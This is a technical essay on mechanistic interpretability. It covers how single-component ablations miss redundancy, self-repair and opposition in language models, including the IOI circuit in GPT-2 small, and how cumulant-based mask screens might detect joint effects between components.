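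*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contained objects, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Patching alone could not show whether the middle-layer activations carried the count in a form the probes couldn't read, or an intermediate signal that later layers used to compute it.

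## Which mechanisms have single-component tests missed in language models?

Researchers can tell a redundant component from an irrelevant one by ablating several components together, but they have done this thoroughly for only a few behaviours. The best-studied is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John.

### The IOI circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads with different functions.

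- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which record what came just before each word.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
- Three name movers attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
- Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
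- Eight backup name movers make up the rest of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by testing each head's direct effect on the output, which leaves out anything the head does through later heads. To check for other heads that do the same job, they ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three different names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, other heads had taken over the job, and they labelled eight of these as backups. One of the negative name movers had also switched from lowering the right answer's logit to raising it.

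Ablating heads one at a time would probably not have revealed the eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues found that single-ablation scores barely distinguish them from the other heads (0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The group ablations didn't find everything either. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should then do about equally well. They did when the removed set was random or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search that added heads to the set one at a time to widen the gap reached a gap of 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Some of what the model does when those heads are missing must therefore happen outside the circuit's 26 heads.

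The MLP layers behaved similarly. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task. This could be due to redundancy or to many small contributions that add up.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might encourage redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without it.

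They measured each layer's importance for recalling facts in two ways, by its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and by how much that logit fell after ablation. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it by less.

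In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average. The amount varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

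Normalisation produces part of the repair without any other component responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%. The remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. This looks like redundancy in the output, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

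Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt, at least in the small Pythia model where Rushing and Nanda checked this.

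They also suggest, more tentatively, that each layer improves on the current prediction, so later heads do work that earlier heads haven't done. When they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names. However, induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired this way, so the idea can't apply to every head.

### Backups and counterweights

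Cancellation by a later neuron is a form of opposition, which is easy to confuse with redundancy because both give a negative pair interaction. In the example with the head and the neuron, the output is 0.3 with both, 1 with only the head, and 0 without the head, so the interaction is 0.3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.7. Ablating only the second component distinguishes the two cases, because removing the opposing neuron raises the output by 0.7, whereas removing a dormant backup changes nothing. Opposition does not require a nonlinearity, since the neuron may multiply the head's signal by −0.7 and so subtract nothing once the head is gone.

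Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is generally opposition of this kind. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength λ of this signal rather than deleting it. λ ran from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and at each strength they measured how much each later component supported the verdict.

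A dormant backup should stay flat until the signal has become weak enough, and then rise. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line from the start:

contribution = constant + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, called "counterweights" because they oppose the signal less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads testable with this method followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

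This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair comes from components that were active all along, but it doesn't show that dormant backups are rare. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth. The share of counterweights in a whole model could be quite different. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The two figures don't conflict, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

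Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from Pythia 410M. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while the heads that suppress copied words lost almost all of their effect.

### The interaction inside a noising effect

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much noising and denoising results differ in real models. Y(c, r) is the output when the component has value c and everything that bypasses it has value r, with later layers recomputed as usual. Here 1 stands for the value from the clean prompt and 0 for the value from the corrupted one.

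noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

pure indirect effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The noising effect is therefore the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, while denoising measures only the pure indirect effect. The interaction is a pair interaction in which the second component is the rest of the model. Every transformer component has such a counterpart, because the residual stream carries information around that component.

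Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at the component's position in the network into the final output. Let δ_M be the change in the component's contribution between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything else in the stream. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

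|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ in that region)

For example, suppose the stream is a single number, Ψ(z) = z², and the corrupted value is 0. If the component adds 1 and the rest adds 3, the interaction is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6, which equals the second derivative, 2, times 1 times 3. If Ψ is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) in the region between the runs, its second derivatives are zero, so the interaction is zero however much the prompts differ.

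The formula suggests that interactions should be small when the two prompts are similar. The table shows how closely the ranking of all of a model's heads by noising effect matches their ranking by pure effect.

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names change places | 0.919 |
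| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three new names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three new names | 0.15 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The lowest correlations may exaggerate the problem. If most heads hardly affect a task, their ranking is close to arbitrary but still counts towards the correlation.

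Interactions are almost absent from most models compiled with Tracr, a common kind of test model. Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly which components a search should find. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of prompts. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add. A search method can therefore score well on these models without handling interactions.

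*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) tested a model of more recent design, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by editing its weights instead of replacing activations. It found a measurable interaction in three of five IOI examples.

### Ranking heads by the noising effect or the pure effect

The next table gives the figures for six heads in the IOI circuit, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts contain three new names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The ranks run from 1 (the largest positive effect) to 144.

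| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |

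L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the interaction cancels nearly nine tenths of it. L9H6 falls from second place to third from last because ablating it improves the model's performance. A researcher who ranked heads by the absolute size of their effects would still find L9H6, in ninth place.

Redundancy with the backups probably explains little of L9H9's interaction. Its pair interactions with the eight backup heads add up to only about −0.3, although those are measured from the intact model and so aren't strictly comparable with −2.281. Opposition from the negative name movers is a likelier explanation. On the clean prompt, they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, which offsets part of L9H9's contribution. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so they can't attend to it and they offset less of that contribution.

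Ranking heads by the pure effect instead leaves out the interaction that can hide the name movers. This returns L9H9 to the top, but most of the heads that detect the repeated name drop down the ranking. The circuit has nine of these, made up of duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by the noising effect, but only L5H5 does by the pure effect, in 19th place.

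These heads affect the output only through later heads. Denoising restores the signal that a name is repeated, in a run on a prompt with three unrelated names. The later heads may respond to the signal, but the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy or avoid, so the logit difference between the two names hardly changes. The pure effect therefore misses serial dependence, just as the noising effect misses redundancy and opposition.

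Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve this. When the prompts differ only by swapping the two names, interactions are small and the two rankings nearly agree, but none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by noising effect. This is presumably because both prompts repeat a name, so the induction heads do the same thing on each.

### Redundancy, serial dependence and opposition between heads

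The interaction with the rest of the model mixes together all of a head's partners. To separate them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a head's noising effect with a particular partner intact and again with that partner ablated. The first figure minus the second is the pair interaction. (They report interactions between heads with the opposite sign.)

| Component | Partner | Effect with partner intact | Effect with partner ablated | Average | Relation |
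|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head L5H5 | S-inhibition head L8H6 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.83 | Serial dependence |
| Backup L10H2 | Three name movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.18 | Redundancy |
| Backup L10H10 | Three name movers | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | Almost none |
| Negative name mover L10H7 | S-inhibition head L8H6 | −1.25 | −0.62 | −0.93 | Opposition |
| Negative name mover L10H7 | Three name movers | −1.25 | 0.27 | −0.49 | Opposition |
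| Backup L11H2 | Three name movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.06 | Opposition |
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 26 circuit heads | 1.44 | −1.08 | 0.18 | Mixed |

L5H5 loses almost half its effect without L8H6, because it works partly through that head. The same pattern appears in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name.

L10H2 behaves like a backup, since its effect becomes six times as large when the name movers are knocked out. But the effects of L10H10 and two other heads labelled as backups hardly change. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown, so a head that was already moving names before the knockout could qualify.

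The last row explains why ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by less (3.68) than ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit (4.75). The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push the model towards the wrong name when it isn't, so ablating them as well restores some of the logit difference.

None of these is a pure interaction, in which every component has an average effect of zero. L11H2 comes closest, with an effect of −0.06 when averaged over the two states of the name movers, but the name movers have a clear average effect. Knocking them out does some damage with L11H2 in place, and about 0.6 logits more without it. The 118 outside heads similarly have an average effect of only 0.18, but the damage from ablating the 26 circuit heads is 4.75 with them and about 2.24 without them. A screen that averaged over masks could easily overlook L11H2 or the outside heads,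 but ablating either from the intact model has a visible effect.

MLP layers can also be partly redundant. In GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years, ablating MLP 1 causes a drop of 0.374 logits and ablating MLP 2 causes a drop of 0.517. Ablating both causes a drop of 1.107, more than the 0.891 expected from adding the two. Single ablations here show that both layers matter but underestimate their combined effect.

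### Six neurons that favour vowels

Shilov and colleagues report the clearest case of single-neuron ablations missing a mechanism. They tested every combination of the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's output probabilities don't change and grows as they move further from the original. Removing all six neurons from the otherwise intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99 on randomly chosen prompts ending in "an".

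Shilov and colleagues tested the combinations in a much reduced model. They first ablated all other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except four that are important on a large share of all prompts. They also used only 100 prompts on which the six neurons had already proved necessary and sufficient as a group.

| Neurons removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
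| The layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| The layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | 2.20 |
| All except the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Ablating neurons one at a time under these conditions would reveal nothing, even though the layer 14 neuron alone produces most of the effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions.

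However, the neurons' effects on the logits may add without interacting. Suppose each neuron adds a fixed amount to the margin between words that begin with a vowel and words that don't, and the intact model gives nearly all its probability to words that begin with a vowel. The divergence is then ln(1 + e^(−margin)). A divergence of 4.56 corresponds to a margin of −4.5, and 0.68 to a margin of about 0, so the layer 14 neuron adds roughly 4.6. By the same reasoning, the layer 12 neuron adds 2.2 and the three weakest together add 2.5. The layer 5 neuron adds about 3.9, since keeping only it and the layer 12 neuron gave a divergence of about 0.2.

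All six together would produce a margin of about 8.6. Removing the layer 14 neuron would leave 4.0, still enough to keep the divergence below 0.02. This rough additive model reproduces the negligible effect of ablating any one neuron. The redundancy may therefore come from a saturated metric, and measuring the logits directly would show whether it does. Either way, the layer 14 neuron has a large effect whenever enough of the others are missing, so this isn't a pure interaction.

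Other groups of neurons have no such backup. When Shilov and colleagues ran the same test on seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

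## Can a cumulant screen be run on a trained network?

Shilov and colleagues could test every combination of the six vowel neurons only because they already knew which six they were. A screen based on joint cumulants might find such a group without that knowledge. No published study appears to have used joint cumulants to locate components in a trained network, but simple calculations show what such a screen would detect and how many runs it would need.

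There are two ways to build a cumulant screen. An activation screen runs the intact network on ordinary inputs and computes the third cumulant of the output and two activations. A mask screen ablates components at random and computes the third cumulant of the output and two components' on/off settings.

### Cumulants of ordinary activations

An activation screen takes little computation, because one pass over a dataset gives every activation. It can go wrong, however, as the two-neuron exclusive-or network shows. In that network, h₁ is the number of inputs, a and b, that are on, h₂ is active only when both are on, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. The averages of h₁, h₂ and the output are 1, 1/4 and 1/2.

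| a | b | Deviations of h₁, h₂ and output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1, −¼, −½ | −1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, −¼, +½ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, −¼, +½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1, +¾, −½ | −3/8 |

The third cumulant is the average of the last column, −1/8. Dividing its absolute value by the product of the three standard deviations (0.71, 0.43 and 0.5) gives an R of 0.82, a very high score. This is a false alarm, because the output is a plain weighted sum of the two neurons and their pair interaction under ablation is zero on every input. As in the waiting-time example, the score is high because the two neurons depend on the same inputs and h₂ is skewed.

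Components that don't affect the output can score even higher. Suppose the network also has two neurons that copy a and b, both with outgoing weights of zero. Their R is 1, the score of a perfect exclusive-or, because the output is the exclusive-or of a and b. An activation screen can therefore show that the network computes an exclusive-or without identifying which neurons compute it.

A cumulant screen can also miss real interactions. If two neurons carry the same fair bit and the output is 1 when either is on, all three variables are identical. Their deviations from the mean are all +½ or all −½ with equal probability, so the cumulant is zero even though the neurons are perfectly redundant.

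False alarms of this kind are probably common in language models. The neurons all respond to the same text, so many of them share causes, and a neuron that is inactive on most tokens has a skewed activation distribution.

The published work closest to an activation screen is probably *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which uses information measures instead of cumulants. It computes the statistical dependence between attention heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT while they process school maths problems. Every group of three heads had a negative score, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But the scores don't involve the model's output, so they can't show which heads affect it.

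The scores may also be an artefact of sample size. Nearly all pairs of BERT heads had a mutual information of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. An estimate from 500 samples would take this value, its maximum, if each head's output were different in every sample, and every triple would then automatically score negative.

### Cumulants of random masks

A mask screen removes the shared causes by making the researcher the only cause. The researcher ablates each component independently with probability q. Let Aᵢ be 1 when component i is off and 0 when it is on, and let V be the model's output on a fixed prompt. If we average V over the settings of all the other components, the result depends only on Aᵢ and Aⱼ. Each takes just two values, so the average always has the form

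α + βAᵢ + γAⱼ + I × AᵢAⱼ

where I is the average pair interaction. (Swapping "on" and "off" for both components doesn't change the pair interaction.) To get the cumulant, we multiply this by (Aᵢ − q)(Aⱼ − q) and average again. The first three terms vanish because each contains a factor that averages zero. In the last term, Aᵢ(Aᵢ − q) averages q − q², or q(1 − q), and the same holds for j. Therefore

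κ₃(V, Aᵢ, Aⱼ) = q²(1 − q)² × average pair interaction

This is the earlier formula for independent binary inputs, with q(1 − q) as the variance of each. Independence holds here by construction, though it often fails in observational data. Two components whose effects simply add therefore have a cumulant of exactly zero. JCIS is guaranteed to keep exactly the relevant pairs only if every irrelevant pair has R = 0, which also becomes a realistic condition.

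The formula is simplest when q = 1/2 and the mask uses +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off. Both mask variables then have mean zero, and the cumulant is the average of V × Mᵢ × Mⱼ, which equals a quarter of the average pair interaction.

| Rule for two components | Pair interaction | Cumulant with ±1 masks |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/4 |
| OR | −1 | −1/4 |
| Exclusive-or | −2 | −1/2 |
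| Addition | 0 | 0 |

So a mask screen would find both the OR that single ablation misses and the exclusive-or that correlation misses. It would also correctly give h₁ and h₂ a score of zero.

This average is a second-order Fourier coefficient, the c(S) from the analysis of resampling, with mask settings in place of activations and a pair as the group S. The cumulant equals the Fourier coefficient for groups of any size, because every correction term in a higher cumulant contains an average of mask variables without the output, which is zero. A fourth cumulant is therefore the average of V × Mᵢ × Mⱼ × Mₖ.

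*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding interactions between the words of a prompt, and gives a reason to prefer Fourier coefficients to the Möbius terms m(T). An earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius terms failed in practice because it amplified noise. A Möbius term for k components adds and subtracts 2ᵏ individual outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all the runs.

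### The steps of a mask screen

A mask screen on a real network would have five steps.

1. Draw N random masks and store them as a table M of +1s and −1s, with one row per mask and one column per component.
2. Run the model once under each mask and record the output, preferably as a difference between logits.
3. Subtract the average output and any large single-component effects. This barely changes the pair scores but reduces their noise.
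4. Multiply each row of M by its output, then multiply the transpose of M by the result and divide by N. This single matrix product gives the score of every pair.
5. Keep the pairs whose scores exceed a threshold, and confirm them by ablating the components together on new prompts.

Reese and colleagues mention one rule for choosing the JCIS threshold, which is to sort the scores and cut at the largest ratio between neighbours, but they warn that this can pick a gap between two tiny scores. In a mask screen, the researcher knows how the masks were generated and can calculate the noise. As a check, the researcher could randomly reassign the outputs to the masks and recompute the scores, because any high score that remains must be due to chance.

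The choice of prompts also matters, because averaging over prompts can cancel an interaction just as it can cancel a single-ablation effect. Measuring the output relative to the right answer helps in some cases. Running a separate screen for each prompt is safer, but it multiplies the computation required.

### How many runs a mask screen needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the output across masks. With N runs, the score of a pair that doesn't interact has an error of about σ/√N. A pair that explains a share s of the output's variance has a true score of √s × σ, which is √(sN) times that error.

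GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form 679,458,816 pairs. With so many pairs, a few would pass a low threshold by chance, so the threshold must be about 6.5 times the error to keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%. A pair that explains 0.1% of the variance reaches this threshold at roughly 42,000 runs, where √(0.001 × N) is about 6.5. If σ is one logit, such a pair has an average interaction of about 0.13 logits.

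| | Heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 144 | 36,864 |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 679 million |
| Threshold, in multiples of the error | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Runs for a mask screen (0.1% of variance) | about 21,000 | about 42,000 |
| Runs for testing every pair directly | 10,441 | about 679 million |

At a hundred runs a second, the screen on neurons would take about seven minutes, compared with 79 days for testing every pair directly on one prompt. The matrix product requires about 57 trillion multiplications, which take a modern graphics processor a few seconds.

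For heads, the mask screen needs more runs than direct testing, and direct testing has no sampling error. The only reason to use masks on heads is to find interactions that appear when other heads are missing.

With 42,000 runs, the screen would still have only a 50% chance of detecting a pair that explains exactly 0.1% of the variance, because noise is as likely to push the pair's score below the threshold as above it. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 61,000 runs. Lowering the threshold to five times the error would reduce the required number of runs to 25,000, but it would also let in about 390 false pairs, which step five could then remove.

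Different pairs explain separate shares of the output's variance, so at most 1,000 of them can each explain 0.1%. If a network spreads its interactions thinly over millions of pairs, a mask screen of this size will find none of them.

### How many components to ablate at once

The calculation assumes q = 1/2, but switching off a random half of a language model usually breaks it. The circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John has 26 heads. A mask that keeps each head with probability one half keeps all 26 about once in 67 million runs. Nearly every run would therefore use a badly damaged model, and the measured interactions would reflect its damaged behavior.

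Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated much smaller fractions. They divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a single vector of weights, and ran it on short stories under 200,000 random masks that each removed 2.5% of the components. At that rate, about half the runs would leave all 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit intact.

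The signal is weaker when components are ablated less often. Two given components are both off in a quarter of the runs when q is 1/2, but in only one run in 1,600 when q is 2.5%, or about 125 of the 200,000 runs. Measured against the spread of the masks, the score is proportional to q(1 − q), which falls from 0.25 to 0.024. The screen would need about 105 times as many runs if σ stayed the same. Because σ also falls when fewer components are off, the screen would need only about ten times as many if most of the variance comes from single-component effects.

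The best value of q also depends on the kind of mechanism. The table gives the average pair interaction between two members of a group of k components, where ablating a component changes its input from 1 to 0.

| Rule for the group | Average pair interaction | k = 3, q = 0.5 | k = 3, q = 0.1 | k = 10, q = 0.5 | k = 10, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1 − q)^(k−2) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.43 |
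| OR | −q^(k−2) | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.004 | −0.00000001 |
| Parity | −2(2q − 1)^(k−2) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.34 |

Two members of an OR group interact only when all the others are off, so at q = 1/2 the cumulant is −1/2ᵏ, a quarter of the value in the table. Going from two interchangeable components to ten makes the signal 256 times smaller, and finding it takes about 65,000 times as many runs if the noise stays the same. Rare ablation makes this much worse for OR groups but has the opposite effect for AND groups, where two members interact only when all the others are on.

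Pair scores cannot detect three-way parity at q = 1/2 because the effects under the third component's two settings cancel out. Changing q prevents this cancellation, just as changing gene frequencies can reveal a pure interaction in genetics. Running one screen with frequent ablation and another with rare ablation would therefore detect more kinds of mechanism than either screen alone.

A screen of triples would find three-way parity directly. GPT-2 small has about 8.3 trillion triples of neurons, but the threshold rises only to about 7.8 times the error, so about 61,000 runs would be enough. Scoring the triples would take around 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ a second. Scoring groups of four on the same processor would take about four years. So computation doesn't rule out screening triples in a small model, but the damage from random masks remains a problem.

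### What pair scores hide

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) object to pair scores on principle. They analyse a model that computes the parity of three bits, and they replace each ablated bit with a random one. Averaged over the random replacements, the output depends on the original bits only when all three are kept, so parity behaves like an AND. Some popular pair scores are then zero, because no pair has an effect by itself. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each pair +1/4 or −1/4.

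Aghilar and colleagues consider both results misleading, which is fair if the aim is to explain the mechanism, since no two bits interact by themselves. But for a screen, a score of 1/4 is a success because it points to the right three components. The average pair interaction is a score of this second kind. Its sign depends on the correct answer, though, so it would still cancel over a balanced set of prompts unless the researcher measured the output relative to that answer.

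They also ran GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task under all 1,024 masks of ten selected heads. For each pair of heads, they recorded the largest positive and largest negative interaction across the other heads' settings, rather than the average. Over the three pairs of name movers, the positive extremes averaged 0.272 and the negative extremes averaged 0.165 in magnitude. Some pairs therefore probably reinforce each other in some settings and interfere with each other in others, so a mask screen would lose part of their signal by averaging. Taking extremes avoids this cancellation, but it requires running every mask and would be very sensitive to noise if only a sample were run.

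### Confirming a candidate pair

The last step is to measure each candidate's pair interaction directly in an otherwise intact model, which takes four runs per prompt. If the replacement activations come from random prompts, Aghilar and colleagues recommend using the same replacements in all four runs. This cancels much of the noise in the pair interaction if runs differing by one component are more alike than runs differing by two.

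A genuine candidate can fail this test. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce the output. Every pair has an average interaction of −1/2 under half-masks, but ablating any two in the intact model does nothing because the third is still on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a group is the sum of its single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. In this example, only the three-way term is nonzero. So if several high-scoring pairs share members, a researcher should also ablate all their members together.

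The sign of the interaction is easy to misread. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six important heads in a transformer that classifies particle jets. In the strongest case, ablating both heads lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while ablating each alone lowered it by amounts that sum to 2.244. The paper calls this redundancy because the joint damage is less than the sum. But ablating redundant components does little damage unless they are removed together. Here, ablating at least one of the heads alone did more damage than ablating both. The pair interaction is +1.512, which suggests that the heads depend on each other and that keeping only one gives later layers a misleading input.

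*Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It concludes that the interactions are mostly noise and that adding up single-neuron effects is good enough. This is weak evidence against interactions in general, because the paper chose neurons for their large individual scores, which excludes neurons that act only in combination. It also relies on correlations of about 0.2 across 16 prompts, too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from none.

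### Existing mask data

Some researchers have already collected the data that a mask screen needs. Shah and colleagues used their 200,000 runs to fit a linear model with one weight per component. On new masks of the same size, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2's actual output, which leaves about 28% of the variance to interactions and estimation error. For Microsoft's Phi-2 answering yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.66, which leaves about 56%.

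Nobody seems to have scored the pairs in these data, although doing so would require no further runs of the model. The 64,512 components form about 2.1 billion pairs, and with 200,000 runs, a cumulant score could detect a pair that explains about 0.02% of the variance on a given story. If the unexplained 28% comes from a few strong pairs, the screen should find them. If it comes from millions of weak ones, the screen would find nothing, and that result would also be informative.

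*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoided breaking the model by ablating attention heads in only three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time. It kept each of the 96 heads in those layers with probability one half in each mask, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. One mask took 1.7 seconds, so 5,000 masks took about two and a half hours on a single H100 processor. With those 5,000 masks, a cumulant screen of all 4,560 pairs of heads could detect a pair that explains about 0.4% of the variance. At the same speed, 42,000 masks would take about 20 hours.

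Two features of this design could create interactions that the intact model doesn't have. Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for missing ones, so the effect of one head depends on how many others in that layer are on. Accuracy is also all-or-nothing on each question, which can make additive effects look redundant. Restricting the masks to three layers also excludes any pair with one head inside those layers and one outside. Kang and colleagues, instead of using random masks, design theirs so that a decoding algorithm can find the interactions without scoring every group.

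### Estimating outputs from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, uses cumulants of activations for a different purpose. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any input. The method, cumulant propagation, comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022).

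The algorithm starts with the means, covariances and higher cumulants of the inputs, up to a chosen order K, and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants by an exact formula. The algorithm approximates the nonlinear step in each layer by expanding the nonlinear function as a series of polynomials. The mean at the final layer is the estimate.

For networks with random weights, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were 10 to 100 times as accurate as ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. They were especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. The method had an error below 30% for events a hundred times too rare for 5,695 sampling runs to detect reliably.

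This work uses cumulants to estimate one average rather than to search for components, and in a random network no particular pair of neurons is expected to stand out. Fischer, René and colleagues followed cumulants through a network in a similar way in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022). Wu and colleagues note that Fischer's group used the method to train small models, including one for handwritten digits, but tracked only means and covariances in practice.

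Trained networks are an open problem for cumulant propagation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular higher-order cumulants can matter much more after training, and that an algorithm would need "advice" about which ones to track. An activation screen might supply some of that advice. False alarms, where a cumulant comes from a shared cause rather than an interaction, would do no harm here because the estimate depends on the activations' cumulants whatever their source.

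## Which methods now search for joint effects, and what have they found?

A researcher who ablates components can choose the masks, unlike a geneticist working with passive data. Flipping one component at a time identifies a parity that would be impractical to find in passive data. Single flips are less useful when a network contains several mechanisms. If the output is a sum of five parities, flipping a component shows that it belongs to at least one of them, but not which components belong together. More elaborate choices of masks can recover the groups.

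### Searching with chosen masks

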